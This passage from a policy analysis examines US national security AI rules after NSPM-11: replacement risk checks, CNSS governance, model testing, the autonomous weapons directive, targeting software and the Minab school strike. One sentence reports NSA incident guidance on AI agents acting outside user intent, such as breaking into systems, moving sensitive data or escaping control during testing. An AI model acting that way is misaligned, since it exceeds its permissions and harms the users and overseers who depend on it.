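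NSPM-11's bar on "ideological bias" had no equivalent among the nine prohibited uses. The White House fact sheet links the subject to a July 2025 executive order by Trump on AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". That order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology. Trump told the budget office to allow exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. NSPM-11 applies its bar to the whole national security enterprise without mentioning an exception.

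Because the term is vague, it could discourage useful work on accuracy. If engineers found that a screening tool made more mistakes about Somali passengers than about others, they might want to retrain it on better data. That would make the tool more reliable, which NSPM-11 also requires, and it would be odd to call the correction ideological. But a cautious manager might avoid measuring errors by ethnicity, given the White House's complaint about Biden's "ideological mandates".

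Applied evenly, the ban would also forbid a model trained to favour the president's own party. Agency heads would have to enforce it against an administration that can dismiss most of them. They have more power over suppliers, because the order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy also covers this ban. A company could therefore lose its contracts over a term the White House has not defined.

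## What replaces the required risk checks, inventories and testing?

The 2024 Framework's twelve checks applied to many more systems than the nine bans, which covered only a few narrow purposes. The checks reached tools that help officials decide whom to watch, label or turn away, for example. Trump ordered a replacement for these checks by 3 September 2026 and required it to stay close to the civilian rules. No version is known to be public, but outsiders can use the civilian rules to work out roughly what a close copy would restore.

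### What applied in the gap

After the rescission, neither set of rules covered national security systems. The White House's Framework was no longer in force, and Vought had excluded these systems from M-25-21.

NSPM-11 still gave agencies general duties to test their AI and keep it controllable. Agencies also had to follow rules on secrecy and computer security, along with whatever remained of their own directives. In March 2026 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises how agencies protect classified information, had issued guidance on using such information with AI tools. ISOO's *Responsible Use of CNSI and CUI with AI* (2026) acknowledges that agencies often adopt AI faster than anyone can write policies to manage its risks.

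A week after NSPM-11, Trump signed a memorandum on the cybersecurity of national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes the civilian cybersecurity standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the minimum for these systems unless the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) decides otherwise.

Those rules cover leaks and intruders, so an agency could obey all of them and still run a tool that labels the wrong people as terrorists.

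### The policy due in September

Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 requires CNSS and the budget office's director to write the new policy. They must coordinate with the president's science and technology adviser and consult the relevant intelligence agencies. The policy must cover the "governance of AI use in national security systems" and contain "implementation and reporting requirements", but the White House did not specify who should report what to whom.

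NSPM-11 also did not require the policy to be published. Biden's NSM-25 had required the Framework to be made public, to the extent feasible and lawful. Under NSPM-12, CNSS keeps its guidance on a portal that the owners and operators of national security systems can reach on unclassified, secret and top secret networks. A binding AI policy could be on that portal without anyone outside government having seen it.

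A published policy might also not have "AI" in its title. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has begun to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

The AI policy may also be late. CNSS was reorganising itself during the same summer. NSPM-12 gave it until 12 July to revise its operating procedures, until 11 August to set its policy priorities for the next year, and until 10 September to review every policy it had issued and not withdrawn. The AI policy was due a week before the end of that review. Public information doesn't show whether the policy missed its deadline or was finished on time but not published.

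### The committee and the NSA director

CNSS is a small body whose directives apply to all national security systems, and the agencies that own or operate those systems "shall comply" with them. In NSPM-12, Trump re-established CNSS and cancelled two older documents on the security of these systems, a 1990 directive and a 2022 Biden memorandum.

Someone on the National Security Council's staff chairs the committee, which has four members. Three of the members, the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the budget office's director, act through their chief information officers, who are in charge of computer systems. The fourth, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), acts through a deputy. Eight other officials, including the Attorney General and the CIA's director, can recommend advisers, and the committee can add more.

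The NSA director influences the committee but does not command it. As "National Manager" for these systems, the director staffs the committee's permanent secretariat, gives it technical advice and assesses how well agencies defend their systems. In response to a serious threat, the director can also issue an emergency directive to another agency without waiting for the committee. The director has less authority over routine rules than before. The committee decides which of the director's existing binding directives to keep and turns those into its own, and the director must then take steps to withdraw the originals. The Pentagon has more influence than its one seat suggests, because the NSA is part of it and its chief information officer oversees the secretariat.

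This structure suits cybersecurity, the subject of NSPM-12, but it suits the old risk checks less well because no member represents privacy or civil liberties. The Framework required a privacy and civil liberties official on every agency's AI governance board. The budget office partly makes up for this, because it wrote the civilian rules and has run them since 2025.

Another possible problem is a clause at the end of NSPM-12 providing that no implementation measure "shall impede the conduct or support of" Pentagon or intelligence activities. If CNSS issued the AI policy under its NSPM-12 powers, an agency might argue that a test delaying an operation was an impediment. CNSS could avoid that argument by relying on NSPM-11 alone, which has no such clause.

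### What a copy of the civilian rules would restore

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. They overlap with much of the Framework's list, but a policy that closely copied them would lose some of the Framework's protections and add a few new ones.

| Subject | 2024 Framework | M-25-21 | Effect of copying M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine | None | Bans not restored |
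| Benefits and risks | No use unless benefits "meaningfully outweigh" remaining risks | Assess both; stop if proper mitigation is impossible | Explicit weighing lost |
| Testing before use | Realistic setting | Tests reflecting expected real-world outcomes | Mostly restored |
| Independent check | Evaluation of the system, where practicable | Review of the impact assessment | Restored in a thinner form |
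| Bias | Look for large performance gaps between demographic groups | Plan for and monitor unlawful discrimination | Separate measurement lost |
| Riskiest uses | Senior leaders approve | Officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept risk | Decision moves down |
| Reports of misuse | Protected channel for staff | Feedback from users and the public | Protection lost |
| Appeals | Government staff only | People affected by AI-enabled decisions, "when appropriate" | Wider |
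| Pilots | Exempt only as controlled tests or trials before purchase | Exempt if limited and certified | Looser |

The change to bias checks would matter most for screening tools. Under M-25-21, an agency must describe any data about legally protected groups and plan against unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't have to compare error rates between groups as a separate step. An agency that skips that comparison may not learn that its tool makes far more mistakes about one nationality than about others.

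Vought exempted pilots from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but he set no maximum number of people or months. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. An intelligence agency with the same exemption could label real passengers at one airport before it had finished an impact assessment, and it could not realistically let suspected terrorists opt out.

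The civilian rules require agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". Biden's Framework offered something similar only to the government's own staff. But officials would have a reason to decide that an appeal over a secret watchlist was inappropriate, since offering one could reveal the list.

The two sets of rules also differ in scope. The Framework presumed a listed use was high-impact if AI "significantly influences" the outcome, while M-25-21's presumption applies when AI is a "principal basis" for a decision. An AI score that only determines which files an analyst opens clearly influences the result, but an agency could argue that the analyst's own reading is the principal basis. M-25-21's fifteen categories also omit some of the Framework's, such as self-spreading malware and intelligence analysis written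 only by AI, though its general definition might still cover those uses case by case.

In April 2025, Vought used M-25-21 to exempt the intelligence agencies from all the minimum practices, even on systems that are not national security systems. The Framework was still in force for their most sensitive work at the time. A new policy that copied the exemption would be highly consistent with the civilian rules, but it would defeat its purpose by leaving out many of the agencies it was meant to govern. The phrase "to the extent appropriate" leaves room to drop the exemption, just as it leaves room to drop the checks.

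### Inventories, waivers and AI officers

A public presidential order no longer requires agencies to list their high-impact AI on national security systems. Civilian inventories continue because they are required under other authorities. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) cites a statute, an executive order from Trump's first term and M-25-21. But Vought exempted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from the inventory requirement, so copying the civilian inventory rules would not restore the old lists.

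NSPM-12 does require agencies to inventory their national security systems each year and make the inventory available to the NSA director. The inventory must state at least how many systems an agency owns or operates and how many of those are national security systems. It need not show which systems use AI or what the AI helps decide, so an agency could report 400 national security systems without disclosing that one of them uses AI to score travellers.

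The Framework's waivers lost their function because the checks they waived are no longer required, and agencies no longer have to publish yearly waiver totals. If the new policy follows M-25-21, waivers would return on similar grounds, and chief AI officers would still have to grant them personally. The officers would have 30 days to report each waiver to the budget office, whereas the Framework gave them three days to tell the president's national security adviser. The public could learn more about waivers than it did under the Framework, which required only totals, because civilian agencies must release a summary and justification for each one, as far as law and policy allow.

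Chief AI officers remain, because M-25-21 requires every agency it covers to have one and makes no exception for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. The large departments must also keep their AI governance boards, which a deputy secretary or equivalent now chairs. The officers have, however, lost their presidential mandate to police AI on national security systems. An officer who objects to an untested tool can still complain to the agency's head, but can no longer refuse a waiver under the Framework.

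### Who tests the models

The government tests AI both to find out whether a company's new model could help someone build a weapon or attack a network, and to find out whether a system works well enough for an agency to use. Biden gave the AI Safety Institute at NIST the lead on unclassified tests for dangers to the public, and left agencies to test the systems they wanted for national security work.

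NSM-25 made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting autonomously and, where appropriate, risks to privacy and free expression. Other agencies had to share their test results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

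The institute still exists, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it may be becoming less independent of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage the centre.

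NSPM-11 orders three testing and assurance projects for the security agencies:

- **A joint assurance strategy.** This was due on 3 October. Its title includes "risk management", but its stated aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems. That covers theft and sabotage better than mistakes about people.
- **Standard test methods.** These were due on the same date. They go to the science adviser and the national cyber director for review before publication, "where appropriate", so some may stay secret.
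- **A test range.** The computing roadmap should include one, but Trump made it subject to Congress providing the money and did not describe what it should contain.

It is unconfirmed whether officials have finished any of the three. The two officials who review the test methods reportedly also help to manage CAISSI. If that report is right, the civilian centre would be a weak outside check on the security agencies' methods.

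The two sides still work together. On 20 October the NSA (2026) joined CAISI and other agencies in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside a user's intent, for example by breaking into a system or moving sensitive data. The guidance is partly for people who defend national security systems, but it is only advice, and it covers agents that escape control during testing, not whether a tool's answers are right.

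### What in-house testing gains and loses

Classified tests can be more realistic than unclassified ones. To find out whether the traveller tool would catch a real plotter, testers need the bookings and intelligence reports from past plots, which an unclassified laboratory cannot have. Invented data may miss whatever made those cases hard to spot. Biden accepted this argument too, since he ordered the NSA and the Energy Department to build classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks.

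Shared methods also let agencies combine results when each has only a few cases. If a tool finds nine of the ten past suspects in one agency's records, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56 per cent to almost 100 (a 95 per cent confidence interval). If agencies pooled 100 cases and the tool found 90, the range would narrow to about 82 to 95 per cent. Under the Framework, each agency could design its own test, which made results harder to combine.

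Secrecy can also stop a company from training its model on the test questions, a problem M-25-21 encourages civilian agencies to check for. This is a reason to hide the test data, but a weak reason to hide the method, such as which error rates the testers measure and what result counts as a failure.

The main drawback is a lack of independence. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are writing the methods for judging tools they want to use, under a president who has told them to adopt AI "without delay". They have stronger reasons to reject a tool that misses terrorists than one that wrongly flags foreigners, who rarely find out why an officer turned them away. Under Biden, agencies also tested their own systems and could choose an evaluator from their own staff, but the rules at least required them to look for wrongful flags.

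On paper, outsiders lose less information than it may seem, because NSM-25 required the institute to report its findings to the president, not to the public. In practice, the change affects how much people can learn about the methods. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of a new process for advanced models remained confidential. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* describes a framework whose details only the participating companies will see. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the outlet that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks without seeing them. Her criticism concerns company models, but it applies more strongly to a tool that can affect whether someone may enter the country.

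### The traveller tool under the current rules

Suppose the intelligence agency wants to start using its traveller-screening tool in December 2026. The tool is part of a national security system, so M-25-21 does not apply. The agency's lawyers would look for the CNSS policy on the committee's portal. If they found it, they would follow it, but outsiders could not tell what it required.

If they found none, the public rules would leave most decisions to the agency. It would have to test the tool, but could choose what to measure and what result was good enough. It would also have to be able to monitor and correct the tool, and to secure it against intruders. The intelligence agencies' own directive might still require an impact assessment, depending on how the lawyers read NSPM-11's cancellation of "associated guidance". No public presidential rule would require the agency to compare the tool's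 errors across nationalities, bring in an independent evaluator or stop using the tool if the false alarms outweighed the benefits.

If Customs and Border Protection ran the same software on an ordinary unclassified system, for border control rather than intelligence, the civilian rules would apply. Those rules presume that risk assessments of foreigners seeking to enter the country are high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The agency would have to assess and test the tool, have someone outside the project review the assessment, train the officers and offer an appeal where appropriate. The tool would normally appear in a public inventory. A passenger wrongly flagged by the software would be better protected if the border agency ran it than if the intelligence agency did, even if the mistake and the officer at the desk were the same.

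## What happens to the rules for autonomous weapons and targeting?

Trump's cancellation of the 2024 Framework did not affect Directive 3000.09, the separate rules for autonomous weapons that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. He ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026 and a review every year. No updated directive, leaked draft or report of a delay had appeared by 6 December 2026, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text.

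Software that helps officers choose targets or estimate civilian deaths is subject to fewer safeguards. The directive covers weapons, and much of this software probably does not count as a weapon. The Framework's rule on casualty estimates ended in June.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon chooses the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. The classification doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is, so an advanced missile that steers itself towards a bomber the pilot picked out is semi-autonomous, while a simple gun that fires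 at any fast-approaching object is autonomous.

A specific target group must be a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as every tank of a certain model. If an officer sends a drone to destroy any tank of that model in a valley, the drone is acting as an autonomous weapon, even though the officer chose the valley and the model.

Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means a person can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. They are still autonomous because they can attack without waiting for that person's approval.

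| System | Category | Senior officials' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot selected | Semi-autonomous | Not needed |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not needed, because it defends a crewed ship against objects |
| Device that automatically jams enemy equipment | Autonomous | Not needed if the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
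| Drone that searches an area for any enemy tank and attacks it | Autonomous | Needed twice |
| Software that attacks computer networks by itself | Outside the directive | Not needed |
| Software that recommends targets to a planner | Probably outside, unless it counts as part of a weapon | Not needed |

### No ban and no human "in the loop"

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. Many people think it does both, even in the Pentagon. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but those words are not in the text. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive under Biden, says the omission was deliberate. He explained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*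 (2025) that some officials wrongly believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, which discouraged the military from developing them.

The directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service explains that humans must therefore be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually.

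Horowitz gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to automatic if too many missiles are arriving for a person to track. The commander exercises human judgment in deciding to use the gun for defence, and the sailor does so in deciding to change modes.

Horowitz also imagines a future missile for battles in which the enemy has jammed all communications. A commander authorises the attack and a pilot fires the missile, which then searches for an aircraft and destroys it. Nobody can call it back. He argues that two people have still exercised judgment and that the commander is accountable, as with today's radar-guided missiles. The comparison is weaker if the missile can choose among aircraft the pilot never identified. It would then be autonomous under the directive and need senior approval.

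Horowitz accepts that some settings are harder for autonomous weapons. Software can recognise ships and aircraft more easily than it can decide whether a particular person is a combatant, and he expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight because its surroundings would vary so much.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. The government had already answered the first point in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, which argued that no single level suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, since a rule strict enough for a drone that targets individual people could make a ship's missile defences useless, but it means the word "appropriate" alone rules out very little. The question of who decides has a partial answer. For weapons that need senior approval,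 three named officials must confirm that the level of judgment is appropriate. For exempt weapons, officials in the ordinary buying and testing process decide.

It is also unclear whether the United States has any offensive weapons of this kind. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorise them. That reading goes further than the text, which requires officials to approve such weapons individually and does not disclose which they have approved. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country is developing or has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

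### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most offensive autonomous weapons need approval at two stages. Before formal development of a weapon starts, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it. Before troops can use it, the Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it. Research and experiments need no approval, but a prototype does if troops take it on real operations, because the directive treats that as fielding.

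At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask for instructions. They need to see a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second stage, the weapon must have been through realistic tests, trained operators must be able to understand it, and engineers must have shown they can quickly reprogram it if it does something unintended. Lawyers must also have finished their review. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon, it must go through both stages again.

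The Congressional Research Service says this review also applies to some semi-autonomous weapons. The directive exempts those with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, but only against "materiel" targets such as missiles and drones. A gun that guarded a base by automatically shooting at people would still need approval.

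If there is an "urgent military need", any of the officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver, whereas waivers under the 2024 Framework lasted at most a year before they had to be renewed. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the weapon would still need the testing and legal review that other parts of the directive require.

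Horowitz calls the review "a simple checklist" of things any weapon should satisfy, and argues that it puts no undue burden on the armed services. He is defending his own office's work and gives no figures for how long a review takes. The checklist's content supports him, since most items repeat requirements that apply to all weapons. The main addition is that three senior people must sign the answers.

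### Testing on paper and in practice

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic testing, including those exempt from senior review. NOTUS reported that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. It does require developers to test whether AI in a weapon is robust, to look for unexpected behaviour, and to test again after software changes. However, it does not set a pass mark for these tests. Developers must "minimize" failures, which the directive explains as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

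Even an unchanged directive could protect people less if the Pentagon cannot carry out the tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for part of this work, and the director's office sets standards for realistic testing and evaluates major weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

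Staff also do not always seem to follow the existing rules. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October report by a congressional watchdog on AI weapons and other projects, including some for recognising targets. Officials acknowledged that these projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy. If these are the guidelines officials meant, a weapons project that ignores them also breaches the directive.

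### The update due in September

NSPM-11 gives little indication of what the new directive should contain. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, emphasised that Trump wanted faster adoption while preserving the chain of command. Either stricter or looser rules could be compatible with that aim.

The Pentagon's rules already exempt some non-lethal weapons from senior review, and they do not require a human in the loop for lethal systems. Small Wars Journal (2026) wrongly implied that they do when it predicted that the Pentagon might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses while "retaining human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Some Democrats in Congress feared that the administration would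 use the rewrite to weaken safety checks.

The Pentagon has not published an update, but Hegseth could have met the deadline by signing a new version without releasing it. That would depart from recent practice. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 directive for public release and briefed reporters the same day, even though Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, and Lawfare found it similar in substance to the 2012 version. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change. If Hegseth signed an update on 3 September, the committees should have been notified by 3 October, but the notice could have been private.

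If a new version appears, the absence of the phrase "in the loop" will not show that Trump has removed a human from anything, because the phrase was never there. These changes would matter more:

- dropping the requirement for appropriate human judgment
- reducing the number of officials who must approve a weapon, or the number of times they must do so
- extending the exemption for defensive weapons to attacks on people
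- letting the Deputy Secretary waive testing as well as senior review

The yearly review may be the more lasting change. Horowitz notes that the Pentagon must already review its directives every ten years. The new cycle is much faster, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* is mistaken to call it the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave NOTUS a good reason for frequent review when he said that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. But a weapon can take years to develop, so its designers might face several sets of rules before it is ready. Staff can also stop work while they wait for new instructions, as the FBI's long pause in approving AI projects in 2024 showed. The reviews would cause less disruption if they usually left the rules unchanged.

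### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the directive's future remained unclear, Hegseth began to reorganise the forces that would use these weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026). Combatant commands run operations in a region or for a particular type of warfare. In the summer, Hegseth had also ordered that a single manager for unmanned systems be appointed, reporting directly to top leadership (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

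The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum, obtained by Vincent, that the team setting up the command wrote on 30 November. The team plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not grant it, the memorandum suggests that Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary", which might let much of the work begin without the full legal status of a combatant command.

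CSIS reports that an existing Pentagon group for autonomous warfare started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the fiscal year 2027 budget request sought roughly $54 billion for it. That is about 240 times as much. If the Pentagon spends even a small part of that on offensive weapons that choose their own targets, the three officials who approve them could have far more work.

The new command would have to follow Directive 3000.09, which applies to all combatant commands. But Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army, Navy and Air Force's powers to develop and buy equipment. The 2023 directive makes the heads of the services, the Special Operations commander and the directors of defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for review. It mentions no other combatant command that develops weapons. Unless the update adds the new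 command, officials could argue about who must submit its drones for approval.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

CSIS wants the Pentagon to use the update to change the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any AI agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or commands one. The existing definition depends on whether a human chooses the target, not on what the weapon is made of. Modern software can combine sensor data, assign targets and recommend when to strike, and CSIS expects it to do so soon without a human operator. CSIS argues that the software would then be selecting and attacking targets in the directive's sense, even though a separate drone or missile did the damage.

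The war in Ukraine supports the first part of this argument. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses around 400 types. Its forces coordinate them through software called Delta. The closest American equivalent is Maven, which Palantir develops. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every combatant command was already using Maven by March 2026, when the Deputy Secretary gave it stable long-term funding.

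The proposal would close a gap in the directive, which excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". If one program chose targets and ordered a hundred simple drones to hit them, officials might review each drone as a semi-autonomous weapon but never review the program itself.

But the new definition would not cover the software that matters most today. A program that recommends a target and waits for an officer's approval cannot attack by itself, so it would not be autonomous under CSIS's wording either. At most it would be semi-autonomous, a category that already includes weapons that alert operators to possible targets and rank selected ones. It would need testing but not senior approval.

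Elsewhere CSIS describes a much wider scope, covering any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". Read literally, that could include a program that plans ammunition deliveries. Software also changes far more often than a missile does, and every substantial change to its algorithms could require another senior review. CSIS wants the military to adopt autonomy faster but does not explain how three officials would keep up with the reviews. A narrower change would work better. The Pentagon could require the directive's tests for all software that recommends targets, and reserve senior review for software that can start an attack without a person's approval.

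Just Security's article proposes smaller changes. In its best example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, they could attack tanks that were never in the formation and that nobody chose as targets.

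The existing directive offers a partial answer. A weapon that cannot complete its attack as the commander intended must stop or ask for instructions. A swarm designed to search for any nearby tank would be autonomous, because a type of tank is not a specific target group. A swarm that tries to recognise the tanks its operator chose, but sometimes gets it wrong, is harder to classify. The Pentagon could settle that case by limiting how long, and over what distance, an operator's choice of a target group remains valid.

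The same article also discusses where AI agents that plan attacks fit into the directive. It points out that a weapon's category can depend on a policy choice as well as its technology. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but operators must approve each attack. A software update could remove that step. The 2023 directive forbids commanders to modify a semi-autonomous weapon in this way without senior approval, but it has no matching rule for planning software that is not part of a weapon.

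### The unpublished targeting doctrine

The Pentagon may already have changed its guidance on how commanders use such software. Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved new targeting doctrine (military guidance on how to plan and fight) in April, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni. The Pentagon had not announced or released the doctrine.

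The blog post describes a shift from humans starting strikes to humans monitoring strikes that AI starts. Commanders would watch for civilians and could veto an attack, sometimes with only seconds to decide. The post is a second-hand summary of an unpublished document, and it is not entirely consistent, because it also calls the AI's output "recommendations".

If nothing happens until an officer accepts a recommendation, the system is at most semi-autonomous. But if the attack goes ahead unless an officer objects, the system is autonomous, and using it offensively requires approval under Directive 3000.09. New doctrine cannot remove that requirement, because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs is under orders to write doctrine that complies with the directive.

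The pace of the war in Iran shows why commanders might want to rely on a veto. The United States hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That volume does not by itself rule out careful review, since seven officers on duty around the clock could spend about ten minutes on each target, and planners can check many targets before a war begins. But if a veto expires in seconds, extra staff would not give anyone longer to examine a target.

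According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can combine Maven with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to list targets by type, such as radar stations. Listing targets is different from controlling a weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses any of the most advanced AI models within autonomous weapons.

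### The lost rule on casualty estimates

Until 5 June 2026, the Framework let military planners use AI to estimate civilian casualties only if they had rigorously tested the system and it was overseen by trained people. NSPM-11 has no equivalent rule. Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't apply to these systems, because it covers weapons and a program that gives a planner an estimate is probably not one. The directive does require that autonomous weapons subject to senior approval account for risks to "non-targets".

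Much of the old rule survives in a weaker form. Its main phrases match the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. Under those principles, staff must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and AI must have "well-defined uses" and undergo testing throughout its life. The principles did not depend on NSM-25, so cancelling it did not end them. But a secretary can change them, and they set no conditions specific to casualty estimates. The October watchdog report also suggests that projects do not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

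Suppose the military has tested a program that counts people in drone footage only in open desert. Planners then use it in a city, where most people are indoors, and it counts two civilians near a target when there are thirty. A commander who trusts that count might, in good faith, approve a strike that the law of war would forbid if the true number were known. Under the old rule, a lawyer on the commander's staff could cite a presidential instruction to object, because the military had not tested the program for use in a city. The lawyer can still cite the 2020 principles and the law of war, but no longer has the presidential instruction, which was the most specific and most senior rule.

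The rule did not prevent the military from using AI to protect civilians. The government has argued since 2018 that automated systems can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less collateral damage. That argument depends on the systems working well, which the required tests were meant to establish.

### The Minab school strike

The best-known recent mistake happened while Biden's rules were formally in force. Early in the war, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to NOTUS, the military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, put the number of children killed at about 120.

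AI's role in the strike is disputed. Newsweek drew on press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The strike took place about three months before Trump cancelled NSM-25, so the cancellation cannot have caused it. The strike also does not show that the old rules were useless. Planners may have ignored the rules, followed them and still failed, or made a mistake in which AI played no important part. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

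Even a well-tested program for estimating casualties can fail if its information is wrong. If planners believed the building was a military site, they might have had no reason to expect children there. The Framework's checks on data quality were more relevant to this kind of mistake, and its general definition of high-impact uses probably covered software that recommends targets. It is not publicly known whether anyone carried out those checks on the targeting software used in Iran.

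The strike also shows the limits of requiring a human in the loop. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. A person who approves a target from an outdated record can make the same mistake as a machine using that record. Human approval helps only if the person has time to question the record and an independent way to check it.

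### The November talks with China

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

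Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the two governments have no agreed text, so they have no shared definition of "involved". If it means a person must authorise an operation, the Pentagon could comply without changing Directive 3000.09, and a missile that chooses its own target after launch would be acceptable. If it means a person must approve every target, the Navy could no longer switch the Phalanx to automatic.

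## Can an AI company still limit how the government uses its models?

AI companies have also limited how the government uses their models. They usually sell access under a usage policy that prohibits certain uses. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both terms were stricter than the government's own rules, since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that senior officials approve, and agencies can lawfully analyse much of the data on Americans that they buy. Because the terms were part of a private contract, Trump could not cancel them along with NSM-25.

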